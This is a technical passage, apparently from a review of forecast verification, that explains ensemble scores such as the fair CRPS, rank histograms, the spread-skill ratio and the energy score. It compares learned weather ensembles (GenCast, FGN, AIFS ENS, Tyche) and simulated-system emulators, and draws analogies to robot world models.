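The correction matters because the credit missing from the ordinary CRPS grows in proportion to the spread. The ordinary CRPS therefore favours overconfident small ensembles, as *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes. If outcomes and members are normally distributed with the same centre, the expected ordinary CRPS of a five-member ensemble is lowest when the spread is only 69% of the correct value. With 50 members, it is lowest at 96%.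 The expected fair CRPS is lowest at the correct spread for any number of members.

This correction assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a learned ensemble weather model, keeps the ordinary CRPS because the model has a limited set of initial states and must reuse them in a larger ensemble. By analogy, a fixed set of five trained networks may also violate the assumption, since each network can repeat its own mistakes in every forecast.

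Even when the assumption holds, the fair CRPS is meaningful only as an average over many cases. For example, the score of a two-member ensemble is zero whenever the outcome falls between the members, no matter how far apart they are.

An alternative to the CRPS is the *ignorance score*, −log f(y), where f(y) is the predicted probability density at the outcome. It penalises confident misses much more heavily. Its error in small ensembles has the opposite sign to that of the CRPS, and *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) shows that the uncorrected score favours ensembles with too much spread.

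With too few cases, a proper score can rank a worse forecast above a better one. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen drew outcomes from a normal distribution and compared the true distribution with four estimated ones, using 50 members each. Over 1,000 cases, a log-normal estimate had a better CRPS than the normal estimate, even though the outcomes were normal. Over a million cases, the normal estimate scored better. When the outcomes came from a skewed distribution, the true distribution ranked only third by CRPS over 1,000 cases. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen advise using several scores and giving confidence intervals.

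### Rank histogram and coverage

To build a *rank histogram*, a forecaster counts how many members lie below the outcome in each case. With M members, the outcome can fall in M + 1 positions. If it behaves like one more member, all positions are equally likely and the histogram is flat. The outcome of 6 °C, for example, lies above all five members, which should happen in one sixth of cases. A U shape usually means that the ensemble is underdispersed, so the outcome falls outside it too often. A hump in the middle suggests too much spread, and a slope suggests a bias.

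By the same reasoning, the full range of a calibrated ensemble with M members should contain the outcome a fraction (M − 1)/(M + 1) of the time, which is 67% for five members and 96% for 50. A developer who expects the range of five members to contain nearly every outcome would wrongly call a calibrated ensemble overconfident.

Hamill showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that a rank histogram can be flat even when the forecasts have opposite biases. Gneiting and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 simulated cases, in which the outcome was normally distributed around a known value with a standard deviation of 1. Hamill's forecaster chose at random among three faulty forecasts: one centred half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one centred correctly but with a standard deviation of 1.3.

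| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Climatology | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All three forecasters had practically flat histograms and nearly perfect coverage, although every forecast from Hamill's forecaster was wrong. Only the interval widths and the CRPS distinguished the three. A rollout's histogram could likewise look flat if the model overestimates a robot's speed on carpet and underestimates it on tile. Separate histograms for the two floors would reveal both biases.

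A U shape is also ambiguous. Hamill notes that it can come from a bias that changes with conditions, in which case adding spread would flatten the histogram without correcting the bias. Measurement error can also push outcomes outside the range of an otherwise good ensemble, so the test must allow for it, for example by adding random errors of the same size to the members. Formal tests of flatness require cases far enough apart in time and space to be independent.

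### Spread-skill ratio

The spread-skill ratio compares the size of the spread with the size of the error:

ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / RMSE

The RMSE is the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean over many cases. The spread is the square root of the average ensemble variance, with each variance calculated using the divisor M − 1. The factor (M + 1)/M, which is the 1 + 1/M in Leith's analysis, accounts for the extra error from averaging only a few members. Without it, even a perfect ensemble would have a ratio of spread to RMSE below one.

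The members 1 to 5 °C have a spread of 1.58. A single error of 3 °C proves little, but suppose that the RMSE over many cases is 3 and the spread stays at 1.58. The ratio is then

√(6/5) × 1.58 / 3 = 0.58

and the ensemble is underdispersed. Papers do not all define the ratio in the same way. Couairon and colleagues divide variance by mean squared error, which would turn 0.58 into 0.33. The ideal value is one in both cases.

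Bias also increases the error, so a low ratio doesn't prove that the spread is too small. In the example, the mean squared error is 9 and the corrected variance is 3. If the model had a constant bias of 2.45 °C, the bias would account for 6 of the 9, and subtracting it from the forecasts would bring the ratio to one. Widening the ensemble would also bring the ratio to one, but the forecasts would still be biased.

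*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) shows that equal spread and error, and a flat rank histogram, are necessary for reliability but not sufficient. Suppose a quantity varies around its long-run average with variance 1. The ensemble mean has variance 0.5 and exaggerates, so on average the outcome departs from the long-run average only 60% as far as predicted. The mean squared error is then 0.9. If a large ensemble of normally distributed members also has a variance of 0.9, the ratio of spread to error is one and the histogram is flat. Yet shrinking every predicted departure by 40% would cut the mean squared error to 0.82. If the spread had been smaller, the diagnostics would have indicated underdispersion, and a developer might have widened the ensemble without correcting the mean. According to the paper, such tuning can make forecasts worse while the diagnostics improve.

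The overall ratio of spread to RMSE can also be one when spread is unrelated to the error in each case. Suppose that the spread of a large ensemble is 1 in half the cases and 3 in the other half, but the RMSE is 2.24 in both halves. The average variance and the mean squared error are both 5, so the overall ratio is one, but the ratios within the halves are 0.45 and 1.34. To detect this problem, a forecaster sorts cases into bins by spread and plots the RMSE of each bin against its spread. *Xaurora* (2026), which describes a generative weather model, does this with points on the map. The points for a reliable ensemble lie on the line where RMSE equals spread, while spread that carries no information about the error gives a flat line. Multiplying all spreads by a constant moves the points horizontally but leaves a flat line flat.

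The correlation between ensemble spread and forecast error is easy to misread. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation. The spread gives the typical size of an error, while the actual error in a single case depends partly on chance. If the spread were 1 or 3 equally often and the errors were normally distributed with those standard deviations, the correlation between spread and absolute error would be only 0.51. For a single quantity with normal errors, it cannot exceed 0.80, although averaging the error over many quantities can raise that limit. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) therefore compares the measured correlation with its theoretical limit. According to Whitaker and Loughe, spread predicts error best when it is unusually large or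 small.

### Errors in joint structure

The CRPS, the spread-skill ratio and an ordinary rank histogram each evaluate one quantity at one lead time. A forecast can do well on all of them and still misrepresent how the steps of a trajectory depend on each other. For example, suppose a robot drifts one metre to the left or right, with equal probability, and stays there for two steps. Ensemble A contains the trajectories left-left and right-right. Ensemble B contains left-right and right-left. At each step, both ensembles have one member on each side, so their single-step scores are identical. But B gives a 100% probability that the robot will be on the left at some point, when the true probability is 50%.

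The *energy score* detects the difference. It has the same form as the CRPS, with distances between whole vectors in place of differences between numbers:

energy score = average of ‖xᵢ − y‖ − ½ × average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Here xᵢ and y can be complete trajectories or complete states. The energy score is 0.71 for A and 1.29 for B. In one dimension it reduces to the CRPS, and like the CRPS it tends to fall as the ensemble grows. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) therefore advises caution when comparing ensembles of different sizes. Quantities with large numerical ranges dominate the energy score because it combines distances, so a robot's joint angles and positions need a common scale before scoring.

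Rank histograms can also check whole trajectories. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated ten-step trajectories whose correlations faded with a time constant of three steps. The forecasts had the right distribution at every step but a time constant of 1.5 or 5, so no single-step check could detect the error. They detected it with the *average rank*, which ranks all the trajectories at each step, averages each trajectory's ranks over the ten steps, and then finds the position of the outcome's average among the members' averages. The histogram was U-shaped for a time constant of 1.5 and humped for 5. When fluctuations fade too quickly, a member's highs and lows cancel over the ten steps, and its average stays too close to the middle. The average rank can miss opposite biases at different steps, because these can also cancel.

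### The skill horizon

Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, used the CRPS to measure how long ECMWF's ensemble stays better than climatology. They took 107 forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each with 51 members and 32 days long. For every start date, they estimated the model's bias at each place and lead time from 500 forecast runs for the previous 20 years, and subtracted it. Their reference was an ensemble of 100 real weather sequences from the same time of year. They defined the skill horizon as the lead time at which the forecast's average CRPS is no longer significantly lower, at the 99% level, than the reference's.

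The horizons below are in days. A ">" means the ensemble still had skill at the longest lead time that could be tested.

| Quantity | Area | Values at one moment | 8-day averages | One moment, only features of about 3,000 km or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500 hPa pressure level | North | 21 | 26 | 23 |
| | South | 19 | 21.5 | 21 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up | North | 23 | > 28 | > 32 |
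| | South | 16.5 | 25 | 23 |
| | Tropics | 22 | > 28 | 26.5 |
| West-east wind at 850 hPa | North | 17 | 23 | 27.5 |
| | South | 15.5 | 20 | 19.5 |
| | Tropics | 21.5 | 26 | 25 |

On average, each extra day of time-averaging added about half a day to the skill horizon, but for tropical temperature at 200 hPa, eight-day averaging lengthened it only from 19.5 to 20.5 days. A model's skill horizon therefore depends on the quantity and scale being forecast.

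Most of these horizons exceed Lorenz's two-week limit, but Buizza and Leutbecher do not dispute his mechanism. Unlike a single forecast, an ensemble can widen towards climatology near the limit while keeping any remaining signal. Slow parts of the climate system, such as the ocean, can still shift the odds of different kinds of weather after the details become unpredictable.

The horizon also depends on bias correction and the number of forecasts tested. Without bias correction, the horizon for tropical temperature at 850 hPa fell from 22 to 12.5 days, and for eight-day averages it fell from more than 28 days to 6.5. Averaging makes an uncorrected bias matter more because it cancels random fluctuations but leaves the bias in place. With 28 forecasts spread over the year, the horizon for the 500 hPa height was 18.5 days in the north and 16.5 in the south, two and a half days shorter than with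 all 107. Fewer forecasts widen the confidence interval, so it reaches zero sooner even if the forecasts are equally good.

Ensemble size can distort the comparison in a similar way. The ordinary CRPS of a perfect ensemble with M members is, on average, 1 + 1/M times that of an infinitely large one. Five random draws from climatology would therefore have a skill of about −19% against 100 draws from the same climatology. The fair CRPS removes this dependence on ensemble size.

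A skill horizon can also extend past the point where forecasts are useful to most users. Buizza and Leutbecher acknowledge that any statistically significant advantage counts as skill, however small, and that few users might benefit from it. An agent with an error tolerance also needs a trust horizon based on that tolerance.

### Plotting scores against lead time

Each of these scores and diagnostics is best plotted against lead time, because pooling lead times can make a poor forecast look calibrated. For example, a 68% interval that contains 95% of outcomes at step 1 and 41% at step 100 has an average coverage of 68% over the two steps. Pooling also inflates the correlation between spread and error, because both usually grow along a rollout. The pooled correlation can be high even if spread and error are uncorrelated at every individual step. Couairon and colleagues avoid this by scoring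 their 32-step rollouts separately at each lead time.

In an invented example, a large ensemble predicts a quantity with a climatological standard deviation of 1. Its errors and members are normally distributed, and the reference forecast is climatology.

| Step | RMSE of the mean | Spread | Spread-skill ratio | CRPS skill | CRPS skill if spread equalled RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
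| 25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

The CRPS skill reaches zero shortly before step 100. At step 100 the ensemble mean is still more accurate than climatology, with an error of 0.9 against 1, but the spread is so small that the ensemble's CRPS is worse than climatology's. With the right spread, a forecast with the same ensemble mean would still have skill.

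A developer can find such crossings by plotting the model's error, Brier score, CRPS and energy score alongside those of each reference forecast. The skill horizon is where the model's curve meets the lowest reference curve. For anomaly correlation, the equivalent threshold is 0.5 if the forecast is a single one with the right variance. Coverage should match its nominal value, and the spread-skill ratio should be one. Climatology meets both targets, so a departure from them shows where the stated uncertainty becomes wrong but does not measure skill. Rank histograms need a separate panel for each of several lead times.

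Because scores are noisy, it is safer to plot the difference in score between model and reference with a confidence interval, and to take the horizon as the first lead time at which the interval includes zero. The interval should come from resampling whole rollouts, since errors at neighbouring steps of one rollout are not independent. If the interval excludes zero through the last step, that step is only a lower bound on the horizon.

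## Evidence from verified weather forecasts

Decades of daily comparisons between ensemble forecasts and observed weather show which methods of generating ensemble members produce a spread that matches the forecast error, and at which lead times. Researchers now test learned weather models the same way.

### How weather services create members

A forecast starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Weather services produce it by *data assimilation*, which combines new observations with a short forecast from an earlier analysis. Both the analysis and the forecast model contain errors, and each method of creating ensemble members mainly represents one of these two sources of error.

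| Method | How it creates members | Error it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of data assimilations | Repeats the assimilation with random errors added to the observations | Starting state |
| Singular vectors | Changes the starting state in the directions in which small differences will grow most over the next day or two | Starting state |
| Bred vectors | Changes the starting state along differences that grew fastest in recent short forecasts | Starting state |
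| Stochastic physics | Randomly varies uncertain parts of the model during the forecast | Model |
| Several models | Runs models with different equations, or separately trained networks | Model |
| Lagged starts | Combines forecasts for the same moment that began at different times | Mainly starting state |

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) explain in *AIFS-CRPS* that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS ENS, combines an ensemble of data assimilations, singular vectors and stochastic physics.

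Adding random noise to the analysis works poorly because errors hardly grow in most directions. Suppose errors can point in 1,000 independent directions, and over two days they grow tenfold in one direction and keep their size in the others. Noise spread evenly over all 1,000 would grow by only 5%. The real error in an analysis lies partly along the fast-growing directions, because the earlier forecasts used to make the analysis have already amplified it.

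These directions can be calculated as singular vectors. A matrix M approximates the model's effect on a small difference δ over a fixed period, and the leading singular vector is the δ of a given size that makes Mδ largest. Bred vectors can be computed using only ordinary forecasts. In *Huge ensembles*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025) start breeding them a few steps before the forecast begins. They add random noise to the analysis, run the model for six hours with and without the noise, and subtract one result from the other. They then rescale the difference to a set size, add it to the next analysis and repeat. With each cycle, the fastest-growing patterns make up more of the difference. The researchers add the final difference to the starting state to make one ensemble member and subtract it to make another.

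Early ensembles were underdispersed largely because they left out model error. ECMWF's first operational ensemble, in 1992, varied only the starting state, which treated the model as perfect. ECMWF added stochastic physics in 1998 to represent model error. If model error caused 40% of the squared error at day five, an ensemble with exactly the right variation in starting states would still have only 60% of the variance it needs, and its spread-skill ratio would be √0.6, or about 0.77.

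Mahesh and colleagues measured how much spread each source of uncertainty contributes to a learned ensemble. They trained 29 spherical Fourier neural operators, networks that process weather maps as sums of waves on a sphere, from different random weights and made forecasts from 52 dates in 2018. When all 29 networks started from the same analysis, the ensemble had too little spread at short lead times because it did not account for errors in the analysis. A single network with 29 bred vectors had too little spread at three to five days, when differences between models also matter. With both sources combined, the ratio of spread to error approached one at longer lead times. By analogy, a robot's ensemble of networks that all start from one noisy sensor reading would be overconfident over the first few steps, however many networks it contained.

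### Lagged ensembles and multi-step losses

Hoffman and Kalnay proposed the lagged ensemble in 1983. It takes almost no extra computation because it reuses existing forecasts. Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Friday noon start from different analyses, so they differ and can serve as two members of the ensemble.

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used this method in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* to compare models built to make single forecasts. They built every ensemble the same way, so differences in spread came mainly from the models. Each ensemble had nine members with start times 12 hours apart, centred on a nominal start between January and October 2018. Some members therefore started later than the nominal time, which is possible only when testing on past weather.

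GraphCast's single forecasts had lower error than those of Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based model, and the gap widened at longer lead times. When the models were compared as lagged ensembles, the three were nearly tied on CRPS and on the error of the ensemble mean. Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level at many lead times. GraphCast's ensemble also had less spread relative to its error than the other two.

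Brenowitz and colleagues suspected GraphCast's training, which minimised squared error over rollouts of up to three days. To test this, they trained a spherical Fourier network on single six-hour steps and then fine-tuned it on rollouts of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps. Longer training rollouts lowered the error of a single forecast, but the ensemble spread fell steadily relative to the error. CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean improved much less than the single-forecast error.

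Lagged members are not interchangeable because some have much more recent information than others, so a spread-to-error ratio of one is not strictly the right target. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore compared the networks with a lagged ensemble of ECMWF's physics-based model, whose spread was about equal to its error. The fine-tuned networks moved further from this reference as the training rollout got longer.

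The cause is the blurring described earlier, since squared error is lowest for the average of the possible outcomes. To see the effect on spread, write the outcome as y = m + e, where m is the part that the starting state determines and e is an unpredictable remainder with mean zero and variance 1. A realistic forecast also contains a remainder of that size, but an independent one. A blurred forecast keeps only a fraction c of it. The mean squared error of a single forecast is then

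MSE = 1 + c²

which is lowest at c = 0, when the forecast contains no unpredictable detail at all. The next table gives the consequences for a large ensemble, assuming normal distributions and members that share the same m.

| Fraction of unpredictable detail, c | RMSE of one forecast | Spread-skill ratio | Average fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 (realistic) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.56 |
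| 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.5 | 0.59 |

Halving the detail from c = 1 to 0.5 cuts the error of a single forecast by 21%. The ensemble mean is no more accurate, because averaging many members would have removed the detail anyway. The ensemble also has only half the spread it should have. A developer who looks only at the error of single forecasts would mistake this for an improvement.

Long training rollouts make smoothing worse because the unpredictable part of the weather grows with lead time. Over six hours this part is small, so minimising squared error removes little detail. Over three days it includes the exact positions of many storms, so the network learns to smooth them out. Results from Mahesh and colleagues, who trained their networks only on single steps, are consistent with this explanation. Their forecasts lost some fine detail in the first day but then kept the same level of detail through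 day 15, whereas GraphCast's forecasts become steadily smoother.

Brenowitz and colleagues found that the network's design had a similar effect. Networks that compressed the weather map less before processing it had more spread, although their skill did not improve much.

### CRPS as a training loss

The last column of the table above suggests a remedy. Average fair CRPS is lowest at c = 1, so a network trained to minimise it gains by keeping a realistic amount of unpredictable detail. The network also needs a source of randomness. During training, it receives the same weather state twice with different random numbers and produces two forecasts, x₁ and x₂. The loss for an outcome y is

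loss = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

If the random numbers don't affect the network's output, the two forecasts are identical, so the last term is zero and does not lower the score. If the network spreads the forecasts too widely, the first term raises the score more than the last term lowers it. Two members are enough for training because the average fair CRPS does not depend on ensemble size. The trained model can produce 50 or more members by drawing new random numbers.

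For two ensemble members, x₁ and x₂, the fair CRPS loss is zero whenever x₁ exactly equals the target y, so the loss does not constrain x₂ in that case. Lang and colleagues note that the low-precision arithmetic common in training makes exact equality more likely. They therefore use an "almost fair" CRPS, a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, tested whether rollout training helps when the loss is CRPS. They compared a reduced version of their model, FGN, with GenCast, an earlier learned ensemble. When trained on single steps, the reduced FGN had a CRPS 2.7% lower than GenCast's on average. Further training on rollouts of up to eight steps widened the advantage to 4%. About 0.1% of the single-step version's forecasts had become physically absurd by day 15, but Alet and colleagues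 found no such cases after rollout training. The damage that Brenowitz and colleagues found therefore comes from combining long rollouts with squared error, and rollout training can be useful with a loss that rewards the right spread.

CRPS scores each location separately, so it does not directly reward realistic relationships between places. FGN encourages these relationships by using only 32 random numbers per time step to vary all 87 million output values, so the whole map has to vary together. When Alet and colleagues scored regional averages, which depend on these relationships, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% lower than GenCast's.

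### Five learned ensembles

Learned ensembles differ mainly in where they introduce randomness. GenCast uses diffusion. For each 12-hour step, a network starts with random noise and repeatedly refines it into a possible next weather state, given the two preceding states. Repeating the whole forecast with new noise produces another ensemble member. GenCast was trained only on single steps, and its starting states include perturbations from an ensemble of data assimilations.

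FGN produces each six-hour step in one pass. The 32 random numbers adjust settings throughout the network, so each pass effectively uses a slightly different network. Alet and colleagues intend these changes to represent aleatoric uncertainty. To represent epistemic uncertainty, they train four separate models and take an equal number of ensemble members from each. During development, tests on a validation year showed that one of the four produced unstable rollouts, and they trained a replacement. Every network in a small ensemble therefore needs to be checked.

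ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS model also takes random numbers into its network, but it uses separate ones for each point on an internal grid. Lang and colleagues trained it on one step, then two, then rollouts of up to 72 hours. Its starting states come from IFS ENS. The ensemble of Mahesh and colleagues has no randomness inside the networks, so all its spread comes from the 29 networks and the bred vectors. They call it a "huge ensemble" because it needs little enough compute to run with 7,424 members, although their main test used 58.

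Tyche, which Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Tyche*, developed, replaces repeated refinement with a single calculation. Imagine a straight path from random noise ε to the next weather state x:

z(t) = (1 − t)x + tε

Similar models learn the velocity at each point on such a path and follow it in many small steps. Tyche's network learns the average velocity u over any stretch of the path, so one subtraction, x̂ = ε − u, gives the forecast. Xu and colleagues then fine-tune Tyche with fair CRPS on its own rollouts, first over one six-hour step and then over two. They report that Tyche produces a 20-member, 15-day forecast in about 62 seconds, compared with about 45 minutes for GenCast on the same coarse grid.

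The results below come from years that the developers kept out of training. A *target* is one combination of quantity, height and lead time.

| Ensemble | Test period | Baseline | CRPS result | Spread-skill ratio by lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GenCast*, 50 members | 2019 | IFS ENS | Significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets | Usually close to 1 |
| FGN of Alet and colleagues, 56 members | 2023 | GenCast | 6.5% lower on average, better on 99.9% of targets | Close to 1 from day 1 to day 15 |
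| AIFS-CRPS of Lang and colleagues, 50 members | February to September 2024 | IFS ENS | About 5–20% lower for most upper-air quantities, but often higher at 100 hPa and above | Above 1 outside the tropics for several quantities, mainly in the earlier part of the forecast |
| Huge ensemble of Mahesh and colleagues, 58 members | 2020 | IFS ENS | 12–18 hours behind on four of five quantities, level on the other | Below 1 at first for all but the 500 hPa height, then approaches 1 |
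| Tyche of Xu and colleagues, 20 members | 2020 | IFS ENS, GenCast and NeuralGCM | Similar for winds up to day 10 | Approaches 1 after a short initial adjustment |

"12–18 hours behind" means that the huge ensemble is as accurate at a given lead time as IFS ENS is at a lead time 12 to 18 hours longer. The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the years, grids and baselines differ. FGN's CRPS was on average 10.8% lower than that of IFS ENS in 2023. Tyche's result is the hardest to interpret because Xu and colleagues compare the finished ensemble with others, which does not show how much of its calibration came from the fine-tuning on rollouts.

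By day 15, a ratio close to one is weak evidence of skill, because climatology has the same ratio. The tests also treat a single analysis as the truth, although it contains errors. As the lead time approaches zero, an ensemble with no spread would therefore score best, so at very short lead times the tests favour ensembles that understate the uncertainty in the starting state.

Changing the starting state cannot always make up for a blurred model, as another test by GenCast's developers shows. They built an ensemble from GraphCast with the same perturbations that they gave GenCast, plus extra random noise to increase the spread. This ensemble was consistently overconfident, with U-shaped rank histograms, and had a lower CRPS than IFS ENS on only 27% of targets. Those targets were mostly at short lead times, before much blurring had accumulated.

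The learned ensembles also stayed useful far beyond the length of their training rollouts. GenCast was trained on single steps and forecasts 30 steps ahead. AIFS-CRPS was trained on rollouts of up to three days, but Lang and colleagues tested it on 46-day forecasts started on 260 dates. It was more skilful than ECMWF's physics-based system for many quantities two to three weeks ahead. At longer lead times, the two had similar skill after Lang and colleagues removed each model's average bias. An agent's training rollouts may therefore not need to be as long as its plans. But long rollouts are easier for the atmosphere than for some robot tasks, because the atmosphere always stays within a familiar range of states, whereas a robot that has fallen over may be in a state that its training data hardly cover.

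### AIFS ENS in daily operation

ECMWF put AIFS-CRPS into operation on 1 July 2025 under the name AIFS ENS (ECMWF, 2025). It produces 51 forecasts at a time and runs alongside IFS ENS. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) compares the two systems over the year to March 2025. AIFS ENS improved on IFS ENS by up to 25% for upper-air quantities. It was better for temperature near the ground at all lead times and for rain in the first half of the forecast, but IFS ENS was better for wind near the ground.

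Some of these results depended on which data the forecasts were scored against. At short lead times, AIFS ENS looked less skilful than IFS ENS when Lang and Magnusson scored both against ECMWF's analyses, which come from the same physics-based system as IFS ENS. The disadvantage disappeared when they scored both against measurements from weather balloons and ground stations.

In operation, AIFS ENS has too much spread for several quantities, which is unusual for a learned ensemble. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* shows the excess between days two and eight for temperature at 850 hPa. The likely cause is that AIFS ENS uses the starting states of IFS ENS. ECMWF added singular vectors to those states partly to give IFS ENS enough spread to match its errors. AIFS ENS has smaller errors, so the same perturbations are too large for it. Lang and colleagues report that spread matched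 error better in early tests with a different perturbation size.

The right amount of perturbation therefore depends on the whole forecasting system, so a developer who replaces the model has to check it again. By analogy, a noise level that gave a robot's old world model the right spread could make a more accurate replacement underconfident. The planner might then reject rollouts it could safely have used.

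ECMWF has since upgraded AIFS ENS to version 2. ECMWF reports that the new version has a revised network and training procedure, was fine-tuned on data up to 2024, and adds wave forecasts. These changes alone do not solve the problem of excess spread, which depends on the starting states as well as the network.

Some years are easier to forecast than others, so ECMWF measures long-term progress by comparing the CRPS of IFS ENS at day five with that of a reference built from ERA5 forecasts, as its newsletter describes. ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather that uses one fixed version of ECMWF's model. A difficult year raises the CRPS of both, so a change in skill relative to the reference mostly reflects a change in the forecasting system. A robotics team could use an old, frozen version of its world model as a reference in the same way.

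### How far the weather evidence reaches

Weather forecasts supply many verified cases, but many of these are not independent. Mahesh and colleagues, for example, tested their ensemble from 732 start times in 2020, but forecasts that start 12 hours apart share most of their weather. If independent cases had to be a week apart, a test year would contain only 52 for any one region.

In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) urge caution about results from one or a few years. They recommend statistical methods that resample across several years, especially for rare extremes. They also warn that developers can choose the scores, quantities and periods that make their model look good. In an analysis of Storm Ciarán in November 2023, learned models generally predicted the storm's track well but missed the strength of its winds, an error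 that an average score may hide.

Bröcker and colleagues ask whether it is circular to train a model on a score and then judge it by the same score. The concern applies to FGN, AIFS-CRPS and Tyche, which all train on a form of CRPS. Other evidence makes it unlikely that their good results are only an artefact of the score. FGN predicted tropical cyclone tracks about a day further ahead than GenCast with the same accuracy, and AIFS ENS did well against station measurements. GenCast did not train on CRPS, yet it had a lower CRPS than IFS ENS on nearly all targets. A robotics team could similarly train on CRPS and then test coverage, whole trajectories and the results of decisions.

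They also suggest comparing forecasts with outcomes in a model's *latent space*, the compressed code in which many networks represent the weather. Researchers would use the model to encode the later analysis, then compare the result with the predicted code. This would suit robot models that never predict a physical state, although a code can leave out details that matter to the user.

Forecast verification can also measure how useful forecasts are for making decisions. If preparing for a heatwave costs one twentieth of the loss it would prevent, it is best to prepare whenever the probability of a heatwave exceeds 5%. A forecast of 3% when the true probability is 6% would therefore lead to the wrong decision. For extreme heat at this cost ratio, GenCast had 1.9 times the economic value of IFS ENS, on a scale where climatology scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. However, this value was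 calculated from past forecasts and assumed costs, and the decision to prepare does not change the weather.

The climate also changes slowly compared with the conditions a robot may meet. Most of these models were trained on about four decades of weather and tested on a year soon afterwards. Bröcker and colleagues expect climate change to matter more for forecasts years or decades ahead, and note that the training data usually omit the effect of carbon dioxide. A robot can face a comparable shift within minutes if it picks up a heavy load or steps from carpet onto ice. Good calibration over a year of weather is weak evidence that a model would stay calibrated after such a change.

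Weather records also cannot show how calibration changes when a planner favours plans whose scores its model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 20 equally good plans. Its predicted score for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and it states this uncertainty correctly. Across all 20 plans, the true score lies within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time. If the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, that prediction is 1.87 too high on average, and the true score lies within one standard deviation of it only 3% of the time.

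## Evidence from simulated physical systems

Nobody can rerun the atmosphere, so a weather forecast can be checked against only one outcome. With a simulator, researchers can restart the true dynamics from any state and measure how much spread a forecast ought to have. *AI Emulation of Stochastic Sudden Stratospheric Warming with Interpretable Latent Structure* (2026) does this with a simple, partly random model of winds in the stratosphere. Rerunning that model shows the one-step spread that a perfect learned copy would have. If the simulator has no randomness and the learned model receives the complete state, the ideal spread is zero, and any spread should reflect the learned model's own errors.

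### Coverage over 100 steps

*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova et al., 2026) compares two kinds of learned ensemble on four simulated deterministic systems. One is a network with random inputs trained on almost fair CRPS, like ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS. The other uses flow matching in a compressed latent space, turning random noise into a forecast in 50 steps. Both have about 80 million parameters and the same computing budget. Each predicts four time steps at once, then continues from its own last prediction.

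The table gives results for the first four steps. The coverage gap is the average difference between stated and actual coverage, for intervals from 5% to 95%.

| System | What it simulates | Coverage gap, CRPS | Coverage gap, flow matching | Spread-skill ratio, CRPS | Spread-skill ratio, flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection–diffusion | A vortex that stretches and fades | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
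| Gray–Scott | Two chemicals that react to form spots, spirals or mazes | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Navier–Stokes | Smoke rising in a closed box | 0.12 | 0.28 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Gross–Pitaevskii | A quantum fluid stirred by a laser beam | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Calibration usually got worse over 100-step rollouts. In the smoke simulation, the CRPS ensemble's 90% intervals contained the true value 73% of the time at the first step and 37% at the last. With flow matching, coverage fell from 60% to 19%. Across the four systems, average coverage over whole rollouts ranged from 43% to 87% for the CRPS ensembles and from 34% to 65% for flow matching.

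Part of this shortfall comes from the ensemble having only ten members. Even the full range of ten calibrated members contains the outcome only 82% of the time, and a 90% interval, with the usual interpolation between members, would contain it about 74% of the time. The CRPS ensemble's 73% coverage at the first step is therefore about what a calibrated ensemble of that size would achieve, but its later fall to 37% is a real loss of calibration.

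The loss is easy to miss in a test of narrow intervals. For every model, the coverage of 10% intervals stayed within nine percentage points of the stated level, but it could not have fallen short by more than ten points.

The smoke results also show that the spread-skill ratio and coverage can disagree. The CRPS ensemble had a ratio of 1.16, a sign of too much spread, yet its intervals contained too few outcomes. Besides ensemble size, a likely reason is that the ratio averages squares, so a few places with large spread dominate it, while coverage counts every place equally. For example, if the spread is 3 and the typical error is 2 at a tenth of the points, and the spread is 0.1 and the typical error 0.2 everywhere else, the overall ratio is 1.44. But with normal errors, only 43% of outcomes fall within one spread of the prediction, instead of 68%.

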